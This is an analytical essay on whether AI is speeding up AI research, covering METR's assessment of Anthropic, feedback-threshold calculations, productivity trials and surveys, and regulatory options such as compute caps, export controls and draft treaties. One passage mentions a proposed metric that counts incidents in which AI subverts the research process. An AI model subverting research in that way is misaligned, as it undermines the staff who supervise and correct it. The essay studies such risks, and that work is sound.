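METR's finding is still stronger evidence of a recent speed-up than anything in the public series, because it includes unreleased models, which cover the months after the last public record. Anthropic had earlier estimated 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's estimate is higher because it includes newer models. A continuing acceleration would produce such an increase, but the increase is far smaller than the margin of error. One year of data after a break is too little to distinguish a single step up in the rate from a rate that is still rising. METR also warns that progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. Outsiders can't check most of this, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

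Even people with access to internal data can be late to notice that a threshold has been crossed. In August, Anthropic reported that its models had not reached the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the models of mid-July had already crossed it. That threshold concerns the pace of progress and doesn't require acceleration to sustain itself. Self-sustaining acceleration would be even harder to detect.

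### Other causes of a bend

A new training method can make a trend steeper without any feedback. The break in 2024 roughly coincides with reasoning models, which developers train largely by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer can check. Epoch AI found no acceleration on a fourth measure, WeirdML, where models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Developers had not trained their models much for such conditions. This suggests that the new method sped up progress on the tasks it suited, though Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models.

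The dates don't match perfectly. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, a forum post, puts the start of the faster trend in METR's data around February or March 2024, months before OpenAI released o1-preview. It also notes that several models without built-in reasoning already fit the faster trend. The break date is so uncertain that a gap of half a year is weak evidence against the explanation.

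Faster growth in compute can have the same effect. Suppose that compute and algorithms each contribute 7 of the 14 points a year. If developers went from increasing training compute fourfold a year to increasing it 16-fold, compute would contribute 14 points and the total would rise to 21. Developers can also move training compute to a method that works better. If reinforcement learning began with 1 per cent of training compute and its share grew tenfold a year, it would use all the training compute after two years, and that source of extra growth would be gone. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* expects progress to slow down in 2026 or 2027 for this reason. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the recent speed-up at Anthropic, but public scores alone could not have shown that.

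The benchmarks change too, and new ones often test different skills. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven new benchmarks entered the ECI around the beginning of July. If new tests favour whatever developers have recently been training for, the latest models will score higher and the curve will steepen at the end. Growth in both the ECI and METR's time horizons seems to have sped up in 2024. But both measures rely heavily on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than agreement between two independent measures would be.

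## Measuring how much AI speeds up AI research

A feedback loop becomes visible in trend curves only after years of data. Researchers can also try to measure the loop directly by estimating how much more research gets done when AI becomes slightly more capable. Cunningham and colleagues use this approach to assess whether AI research has already passed the threshold.

### A threshold of 15 per cent per point

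Their condition multiplies three numbers, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1:

| Number | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Return to research | 1 | Efficiency and research effort have each grown about threefold a year |
| ECI points gained from one per cent more efficiency | 0.065 | How ECI scores rise with training compute |
| Percentage rise in research effort from one more ECI point | unknown | Almost no evidence |

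Each additional point on the index therefore has to raise research effort by more than about 15.4 per cent, which Cunningham and colleagues round to 15 per cent. At that level, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises the index by 0.065 points and research effort by 1 per cent (0.065 × 15.4). With a return of 1, this is just enough to produce another 1 per cent gain in efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive.

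To estimate the speedup per point, the paper starts from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 with its coding agent, Claude Code. Studies at the time had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in April 2026 Anthropic reported that its staff felt about four times as productive with Claude Mythos Preview. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. The paper concludes that acceleration is probably not yet self-sustaining, because that would take 15 per cent a point.

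The fourfold gain and the 16 points refer to different models, so the estimate is rough. In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### How much depends on algorithmic progress

The calculation uses a single estimate of algorithmic efficiency growth, threefold a year. Other published estimates give different thresholds in the same formula, with research effort still growing threefold a year. The last column shows each threshold compounded continuously over the 16 points.

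| Growth in efficiency per year | Threshold per ECI point | Rise in research effort needed over 16 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× | 18% | 19× |
| 3× | 15% | 12× |
| 6× | 9% | 4.5× |
| 10× | 7% | 3.2× |

A fourfold uplift falls just short of the threshold if algorithmic efficiency grows sixfold a year, but is more than enough if efficiency grows tenfold, as Anson Ho guesses. The conclusion therefore depends on the rate of efficiency growth, which researchers dispute.

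However, the higher growth rates are hard to reconcile with the rest of the calculation. If each one per cent gain in efficiency adds 0.065 points to the index, a tenfold rise adds 15 points. The record score has risen by only about 14 points a year, so additional training compute would have contributed nothing. If compute also grew 4.4-fold a year, each one per cent gain in efficiency must have added fewer than 0.065 points. Adjusting for this puts the thresholds for the four growth rates between 13 and 21 per cent, all above 9 per cent. Epoch AI's analysis of the year to February 2026 suggests that training compute has recently grown little, in which case the adjustment is unnecessary.

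The 9 per cent is probably also too high, even if the staff's answers were accurate. Research also needs experimental compute, so making people four times as productive makes research less than four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour productivity raises research effort by a factor of only 1.6, or about 3 per cent a point.

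Faster growth in research inputs would raise the threshold. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If running these models made up 5 per cent of research spending, total research effort would grow about 4.5-fold a year instead of threefold for as long as that growth lasted. The threshold would then be 21 per cent, unless algorithmic progress sped up too.

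The 9 per cent figure may also be too low, because it is an average over 16 points, whereas the threshold depends on the value of the next point. For example, if AI had doubled productivity over the first 12 points and doubled it again over the last 4, the average would still be 9 per cent, but the last 4 points would have added about 17 per cent each. Cunningham and colleagues expect later points to add more than earlier ones.

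The paper also describes a way to estimate the unknown number without asking staff. It treats a more capable model as equivalent to additional copies of the old one. Older estimates imply that one ECI point is worth 15 to 30 per cent more copies. The effect on research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. To reach the threshold of 15.4 per cent, a company would have to spend at least half of its research budget on running AI researchers. No public data show the actual share, though the paper assumes it is still low. The estimates of how many copies a better model is worth are also out of date and combine studies of different tasks.

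### What people report and what trials find

METR has run randomised trials in which software developers did some tasks with AI and others without it. The results METR (2026) published in February are much less dramatic than the staff reports. METR (2026) also surveyed technical workers in the spring, asking separately how much faster AI made them and how much more value they produced. The two can differ because people use AI for things they wouldn't otherwise have done. If a researcher makes ten charts in the time one used to take, but nine of them are useless, the work isn't ten times as valuable.

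| Who | When | Effect of AI | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source developers, trial | Early 2025 | Tasks took 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) | Old AI tools |
| Some of the same developers, trial | Late 2025 | Tasks took 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) | Developers avoided tasks where they expected AI to help most |
| New developers, trial | Late 2025 | Tasks took 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) | The same |
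| Technical workers, METR survey | Early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive | Self-reports |
| Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 4 times as productive | Self-reports |
| Anthropic staff using the best internal model | October 2026 | 12 times as productive | Informal polls on Slack |

The two kinds of evidence err in opposite directions. By late 2025, some developers refused to join the trial or kept certain tasks out of it because they didn't want to work without AI, so the trial missed much of the work that AI speeds up most. Many developers also run several AI agents at once, so the time they spend on one task is no longer a good measure of how much they get done. For these reasons, METR now considers the design unreliable.

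Self-reports are likely to be too high, and METR's earlier trial found that developers' estimates of their own speed-up can be quite unreliable. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. For later surveys, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) recommends that Anthropic frame the questions differently, ask more people and let them give more precise answers.

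Even an accurate figure for individual productivity would be hard to convert into a figure for overall progress. Anthropic estimated that staff productivity would have to rise roughly 40-fold, about ten times the uplift it observed, to double its overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate and argues that speeding up labour 40-fold would much more than double progress. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, a 40-fold uplift would raise effort 3.4-fold.

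The estimated speed-up depends heavily on how productivity gains are converted into research progress. If 40-fold productivity only doubles progress, and every doubling of productivity has the same proportional effect, fourfold productivity speeds up progress by 30 per cent and 12-fold by 60 per cent. If labour counts for a third of research effort, the same gains raise that effort by 60 and 130 per cent. A company whose staff become 12 times as productive might therefore progress only about twice as fast.

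The polls also give some indication of what the latest points are worth. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic's staff reported twice the productivity gain with the newest internal model that they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Assuming research effort also doubled, the 15 per cent threshold would be met if the new model scored less than about 4.5 points higher than Mythos 5. If labour counts for a third, the gap would have to be less than 1.5 points. Neither the model's score nor the polls' accuracy is publicly known, and Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence.

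Counting output, like asking people, doesn't reliably show how much AI speeds up research. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In a forum post about this figure, Thomas Kwa of METR considers what follows if research also needs other work, such as interpreting results, that nothing can replace. If that work took half of researchers' time before AI, even instant coding could only double the amount of useful code. An eightfold increase must then mean that the other work also got faster, that it was less of a constraint than assumed, or that much of the extra code adds little to research. Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree about the assumptions.

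### How much research AI does on its own

Laboratories have also started to measure how much of their research AI carries out. According to an index Anthropic published in September 2026, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Models collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the tasks, but completed none of them autonomously. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

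The index measures the share of research work that AI does, and the same share can correspond to different speed-ups. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would be 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). If AI also made people twice as fast at the remaining 74 per cent, research would be 2.7 times as fast (2/0.74).

In a September 2026 essay sceptical of an intelligence explosion, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam discusses OpenAI's records of how its models perform on real research tasks. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, the models succeeded without help only 86 per cent of the time. Over the first seven months of the year, the task length at which they succeeded 80 per cent of the time was about 15 minutes, and July was no better than the average.

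Naam contrasts OpenAI's figure for research tasks with benchmark results. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview could complete 80 per cent of coding tasks that take people three hours. A rule of thumb based on the ECI gives about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 times OpenAI's figure for research tasks. Naam acknowledges that the tasks differ, but the comparison is still a good reason not to treat a time horizon on tidy, automatically graded tasks as a measure of research ability.

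It is weaker evidence about the speed of research with people involved. If each task had an 86 per cent chance of success, a model working alone would almost never complete a 40-hour project of 160 quarter-hour tasks. But a person would need to intervene in only about 22 of the tasks, so the model could still save a great deal of time. The flat trend is also hard to interpret because researchers choose which tasks to give the models. If they hand over harder tasks as the models improve, the success rate can stay the same while the models become more useful.

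### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far on the overall effect comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

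METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team. METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If the pace doubled and AI caused 80 per cent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. The same calculation gives 1.2 for METR's lower figure and 2.1 for its upper one.

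The 80 per cent figure is a judgement, since nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. Ruling out faster growth in training compute still leaves other possible causes, such as more staff or a lucky discovery. METR thinks non-AI factors probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025.

The doubling is also less certain than its confidence interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 when it analysed the benchmark data in other reasonable ways, and 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR says the 1.4 figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

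The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describe Anthropic's internal version of the index as covering about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. In the spring, estimates of how much Anthropic's growth rate on this index had risen depended heavily on where the break in the trend was placed. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports a 1.86-fold rise if the break came at Claude Opus 4.5 and a 4.28-fold rise if it came at Claude Opus 4.6. The 4.28 figure rested on very few models, and more data have since made such extreme results less likely.

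METR's finding surprised some specialists. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic had been more cautious in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it plausible that the true factor was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, which is indistinguishable from 2 given the uncertainty in these estimates.

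In the simple model described earlier, where growing compute drives progress and feedback multiplies it, a reproduction number of 0.4 eventually makes progress 1.7 times as fast. METR's result is therefore compatible with a loop well below the threshold. But the speed-up takes time to build, so the result could also reflect an early stage of a much stronger loop.

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that publishing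 exactly what drives the speed-up could help others go faster too, and promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

### Is the loop five to ten times too weak?

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' inputs can produce a gap of this size. Their threshold of 15 per cent is less than twice their estimate of 9 per cent, but if labour accounts for only a third of research effort, the estimate drops to 3 per cent and the gap is about fivefold. If Anthropic is right that doubling progress would take a 40-fold uplift, the gap is about ninefold.

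With more optimistic inputs of tenfold growth in efficiency and a full fourfold rise in research effort, the loop is already slightly above the threshold. Neither combination is very plausible, but the more pessimistic one seems closer to the truth because it doesn't treat a self-reported productivity gain as an equal gain in research. All of these gaps are based on an average over 2025 and early 2026, however. If the value of each ECI point is rising, a fivefold gap could close much sooner than one would expect from its size.

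The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is likely. The economist Noah Smith summarises their work on his blog, Noahpinion. They find that AI progress has accelerated, but that each unit of progress has cost more than the one before. They also estimate an economic model and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

Rising costs are weaker evidence against an explosion than they appear if progress is measured in points on an index such as the ECI. A developer who relied on compute alone would need about 17 per cent more compute for each additional point, so each point would cost more than the last even if researchers were as productive as ever. The conclusion that ideas are getting harder to find is more relevant, but it counts against an explosion only if the difficulty grows faster than AI adds research effort.

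Smith also quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who makes a case for a stronger loop. In about three years, AI went from failing at simple addition to solving a famous open problem in mathematics. Patel argues that AI research is similar to mathematics, because developers can check the results and give models thousands of rounds of practice. Today's AIs work about ten times as fast as people, and automated researchers would also work nights and weekends, so each could do roughly 50 times as much in a week as a human researcher.

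The comparison with mathematics leaves out the compute that AI experiments need, since checking a formal proof by computer takes little. A researcher who works 50 times as fast would produce 50 times as many ideas to test on the same chips. Patel's argument is therefore strongest for improvements that can be tested with small experiments and for building training environments.

### The missing measurements

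Better data could resolve much of this disagreement. Cunningham and colleagues list what AI companies could measure and, in their view, feasibly publish:

| Measurement | What it would settle |
|---|---|
| Training compute of models released since 2024, and efficiency gains at several scales | Whether the threshold is nearer 7 or 18 per cent |
| Research spending on staff, experiments and running AI, over time | How fast research effort grows, and how much each input contributes |
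| Progress that managers would expect with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both | Whether a shortage of chips would cancel out gains in labour |
| Share of technical advances that AI produced | How much AI contributes beyond helping people |
| Controlled trials with more and less capable models | How much one more ECI point adds to researchers' productivity |

The trials would address the biggest unknown. METR's trials have so far compared AI with no AI, but the threshold depends on the difference between one model and a slightly better one. The new trials would also need to be more precise, because the confidence intervals in the two late-2025 results were 24 and 47 percentage points wide, too wide to detect a 15 per cent gain reliably. A company could instead compare models five ECI points apart. At the threshold, research effort would more than double over that distance, which would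 be far easier to detect.

Such a trial would measure what researchers get done, so the company would still have to convert the result into research effort using the data on spending and compute. Researchers would also have to accept working with the older model, and the late-2025 trial showed that many developers won't. According to The Decoder, METR considers a controlled experiment on researchers hard to organise but extremely informative. METR's alternative, the expenditure horizon, measures when AI agents become more expensive than people. It shows what AI can do alone but reveals very little about how much AI speeds up human researchers.

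*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics that companies could track continuously. One is the capital share of research spending, the part that goes on things like chips rather than people. It should rise as AI takes over work from staff, but it also rises when a company buys more chips for experiments. Another metric, how researchers spend their time, could help distinguish between these two causes. If researchers stopped writing code and spent most of their day checking AI's results, that would be much better evidence of automation than a larger bill for chips. The paper also proposes that companies count incidents in which AI subverts the research process, because a laboratory could automate its work faster than its staff can supervise it.

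Most items on the list are growth rates, shares and survey answers, from which competitors would learn less than from a description of the methods behind the speed-up. Some of the numbers are still sensitive, because a rival could use them to work out how a company divides its chips between experiments and training. An outside evaluator with METR's level of access could publish the product of the three terms without the inputs, but the public would then have to trust the evaluator's calculation.

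## What controls on scaling do to growth

Governments and companies can limit AI development without measuring the feedback exactly. In Burtsev's terms, a limit can lower the pace of research, weaken the feedback, or lengthen the delay before one improvement helps produce the next. A lower pace or a longer delay makes an acceleration build more slowly, but only weaker feedback can end it by bringing the reproduction number, R, below 1.

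| What the control limits | Example | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Size of training runs | A maximum number of FLOP per model | Lowers the pace, and weakens the feedback if better methods need larger runs |
| Stock of chips | Export controls, limits on purchases | Lowers the pace, and weakens the feedback that runs through revenue |
| Power | A limit on a site's electricity | The same as for chips, but looser each year as chips become more efficient |
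| Use of AI in AI research | Human checks, or a ban on using the newest models | Weakens the feedback or lengthens the delay |
| Development cycle | A minimum time between models | Lengthens the delay |
| Sharing of results | Limits on publishing methods or models | Weakens the feedback between laboratories |

Human checks can weaken the feedback because R depends on how much of each gain survives the development process. In the earlier example, half of the gain survives and R is 1.25. If stricter checks reduce that share to 35 per cent, R falls to 0.88 and successive gains shrink toward zero.

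In Burtsev's model, a delay slows growth but does not change R, so the acceleration continues. One option in *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is for regulators to let companies use only older models for AI research, for example with a lag of nine months. With a damping rate of 1 a year in Burtsev's model, adding nine months to a half-year delay lengthens the doubling time of a lead from 10.7 to 16 years if R is 1.1, and from 1.3 to 2.1 years if R is 2.

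Slowing AI development can require a surprisingly large cut in compute. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) uses an economic model to study the group's options during the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top experts at almost every cognitive task. Without intervention, this period lasts 18 months. Cutting the share of compute that goes to capability research from 50 to 7.7 per cent extends it to 30 months. Research slows by a factor of only 2.5 because Gan assumes that its speed rises with the square root of compute. If the regulator instead relied only on a lag on research models, it would have to make researchers use models 21 months old to delay development by a year. These figures are based on forecasters' judgements, not measurements.

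Rules about the development cycle can be easy to check. The forum post *What about AI slowdowns instead of pauses?* suggests spacing out frontier releases by calendar time, since anyone can see when a company releases a model. But companies use new models internally before they release them, so a rule about release dates alone would barely slow the feedback. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when a model fails an evaluation for dangerous capabilities, its developer pause some of its work and other developers pause related work until adequate precautions are in place.

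Limits on sharing matter most when no laboratory's own R is above the threshold of 1. In Burtsev's example, two laboratories with an R of 0.7 each reach 1.1 together. If secrecy halves what they pass on to each other, their combined R falls to 0.9. Secrecy would have much less effect on a laboratory whose own R was already above 1, and it could slow the spread of safety methods.

A one-off cut in the number of AI chips would delay growth by a fixed amount of time. If a government took away half of the world's AI chips and then let the stock grow at the latest rate of 2.6-fold a year, the stock would return to its earlier size in about nine months. Halving the growth rate would instead leave the stock further behind its original path each year.

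### How a fixed cap erodes

A fixed cap on training compute allows better models every year because algorithmic efficiency keeps rising. If efficiency triples each year, then after three years a cap of 10^24 FLOP would allow models that would take 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train with today's methods. Regulators would have to lower the cap to about 4 × 10^22 FLOP to keep the permitted capability constant. If efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, the cap would allow models that would take 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP today, and regulators would have to lower it to about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

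Which figure applies depends on whether algorithmic progress needs growing compute. Estimates of about threefold come from years in which training compute grew four- or fivefold annually, while 1.5-fold is Cunningham and colleagues' figure for progress at small scale. Jones's equation gives further possibilities. Suppose efficiency starts out growing threefold a year and β, the rate at which ideas get harder to find, is 0.6:

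| Progress under the cap | Efficiency gain after two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold every year | 2.3× | 3.4× |
| Threefold at first, with research effort fixed | 4.1× | 6.2× |
| Threefold every year | 9× | 27× |
| Threefold at first, with AI researchers and p = 1.3 | 36× | over a million, near the formula's singularity |

In the second row, a 27-fold gain takes more than nine years. In the last row, the software loop sustains its own acceleration, so a fixed cap soon becomes useless. How long a cap remains useful therefore depends partly on whether a software explosion is possible.

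The second row also requires a limit on all research compute, which a cap on the size of single training runs doesn't provide. Final training runs use a minority of research compute, and a company barred from training a larger model can use the extra chips for experiments instead. That might speed up the search for algorithms that get more out of the permitted run. The blogger felipecalerof's *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* proposes a hard cap on total research compute and a progressive tax below it, with the cap on single runs kept as a backstop.

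In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 pre-training innovations used by the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute for the experiments in each original paper. A cap at the compute used to train GPT-2 would have ruled out only about half of them, and so would a cap of eight H100 chips. The researchers who introduced the Transformer trained all their models on one machine with eight older chips. A quarter of the 36 innovations needed almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing mathematically identical operations, though testing these can take many chips at once.

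Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. His count gives reason to doubt that moderate caps would stop discovery, but it leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything closed laboratories kept secret. It also gives a minor refinement the same weight as the Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, so researchers under a tight cap could have discovered it and still missed most of its benefit. However, scarcity would also have pushed researchers towards experiments that needed less compute.

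The compute used to develop these innovations has also been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continues, the median innovation in 2028 will take about 10^24 FLOP and the equivalent of a thousand H100s. Compute caps well below the frontier could then slow discovery more than they would have in the past.

### A forecast for slower compute growth

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated what would happen if compute kept growing but more slowly. In their model, METR's time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithmic efficiency follows Jones's equation with experimental compute as the only research input. When compute grows steadily, efficiency ends up growing at a rate proportional to it, and so does the time horizon:

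growth of horizon = e × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Here e is the percentage rise in the horizon from one per cent more training compute, and λ/β is the return to research. With their estimate of 0.454 for e and a return of about 0.95, the horizon grows about 0.89 per cent for each one per cent increase in compute. If compute growth slowed from fourfold to twofold a year, its logarithmic growth rate would halve, so a horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen.

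One forecast bases future compute on OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth stays close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. In that forecast, AI would reach a one-month time horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029, and at 80 per cent reliability seven years later than the old trend suggests. The delay is longer for more demanding milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

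Whitfill and colleagues tested the assumption that e is constant on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, each of which uses the same methods at different sizes. A single slope explained about 91 per cent of the variation within the groups, and 95 per cent after they adjusted for how well each developer had balanced model size and data. The largest models did slightly worse than a straight line predicts. If returns do diminish in this way, the delay to a one-week horizon grows from two years to seven.

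The forecast excludes a software explosion because it assumes that more researchers, human or AI, can't speed up progress. Including human staff in the model makes little difference, since halving compute growth would still reduce horizon growth by about 45 per cent, instead of 50. But that calculation assumes staff grow 1.6-fold a year. If AI made research labour grow much faster, and that labour could replace experiments, a compute slowdown would matter less. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, METR expects limits on compute to slow their growth only "somewhat", because companies would invest more in algorithms.

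Recent data also count against strict proportionality. OpenAI's total compute grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, yet METR's doubling time since 2024 is about three months, compared with seven over the longer period. Something besides compute growth must have contributed, perhaps the new training methods behind reasoning models. The forecast dates are therefore probably too late, but the model still gives a useful estimate of how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay progress if experiments are the main constraint.

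### Thresholds in law

Current laws use training compute to decide which developers have duties, but none caps it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Developers of such models must assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and require large developers to publish their safety procedures and report serious incidents.

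Grok 4 was trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above all these thresholds, and the three laws would not stop xAI from training a model with ten times as much compute. The laws probably have little direct effect on growth, except where safety work delays a release. Governments can use them to identify which developers a stricter rule would have to cover.

These thresholds become less effective over time too. If efficiency triples every year, a result that takes 10^26 FLOP now would take 3.7 × 10^24 in three years, which is also below the European threshold. The newest frontier models will stay above the thresholds as long as companies keep using more compute, but smaller developers will be able to match today's frontier models without triggering the duties. The European Commission can adjust its threshold, though it would have to keep doing so.

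Some proposals go further and set a ceiling. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, suggests limiting training compute to 10^27 FLOP, about twice what was used to train Grok 4. A distilled model's total would include the compute used to train the larger model it learned from, so developers couldn't get around the limit by training a giant model and releasing a small copy. Discarded trials wouldn't count, which would leave experiments largely unrestricted.

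### Export controls

Export controls limit the stock of chips in particular countries. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022 and has changed the rules several times. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) reports that Chinese firms use weaker chips that comply with the controls, and probably also cloud compute and smuggled chips.

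The effect of the controls is hard to isolate because nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built without them. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage over its closest rival at four to eight months. A gap that short shows that the controls have not produced a lead of years, but Chinese companies could still be seriously short of chips. In MIRI's study of catching up, the compute needed to match an existing result falls 16-fold a year on the median line. At that rate, a company with a quarter of the leader's compute could match the leader's results six months later.

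A constant handicap therefore delays a rival without lowering its growth rate. Controls would widen the gap only if they made the rival's compute grow more slowly than the leader's.

Barnett infers from his catalogue that American export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in rival states, which already have enough hardware for the necessary experiments. This is plausible for single ideas of the kind he studied, but a company's stock of chips also determines how many experiments it can run at once and how many AI systems it can use as researchers. If AI takes over more of the research, controls that did little to slow algorithmic progress in 2025 could slow it much more later.

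### Draft treaties

A national cap leaves other countries free to continue, so several researchers have drafted international ones. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) is less strict and proposes a compute threshold that triggers audits. An international network of AI safety institutes could then pause development if it found the risks unacceptable.

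The most detailed draft comes from MIRI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China with these limits:

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
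| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in monitored facilities |
| Research that advances AI towards superintelligence or undermines verification | Prohibited |

The limits are strict by current standards. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and training gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, took about 5 × 10^24. Developers could keep running existing models, but they could not train new ones with that much compute. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and the coalition would track new chips from the factory onward.

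The limit of 16 chips explains why the draft also restricts research. At 30 per cent of their peak speed, 16 H100s need about 24 days to perform 10^22 FLOP and more than six years to perform 10^24. A secret group with that many chips is therefore nearly harmless today by the treaty's standards. But if efficiency rose 27-fold, the same chips could match today's 10^24 FLOP model in three months. Eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations catalogued by Barnett, who also co-wrote the treaty.

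Restricting research would therefore protect the compute limits, and it would also slow the acceleration itself by weakening the software loop. Research restrictions are much harder to verify than limits on chips because research leaves no comparable physical trace. Scher and colleagues would rely on methods such as interviews and whistleblowers. They think their scheme would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist and that further advances could make it less effective. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without global enforcement might hold for a couple of years.

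### A claimed guarantee for power caps

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, make a stronger claim for a simpler instrument. They present power caps, among other controls, as having provable guarantees that keep the growth of AI capability within safe bounds. Their central inequality is

İ ≤ Φ(I) × φ

where I is capability and İ is its increase per unit of time. Φ(I) describes how strongly existing capability speeds up further improvement, and φ is a ceiling that comes from the hardware. The link to power is Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. A site with limited power can erase only so many bits a second, and multiplying that number by the largest possible capability gain per bit gives φ.

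If φ is finite and Φ(I) grows no faster than roughly in proportion to I, capability can't become infinite in a finite time. The mathematics is standard, and the result depends mainly on the assumption about Φ. Constant power allows exponential growth if Φ(I) = I, but the same power cap allows a singularity if Φ(I) = I², and halving the power then only doubles the time until it arrives. Assuming that Φ grows no faster than I therefore presupposes the point in dispute, which is whether feedback within a fixed power budget is too weak for a singularity.

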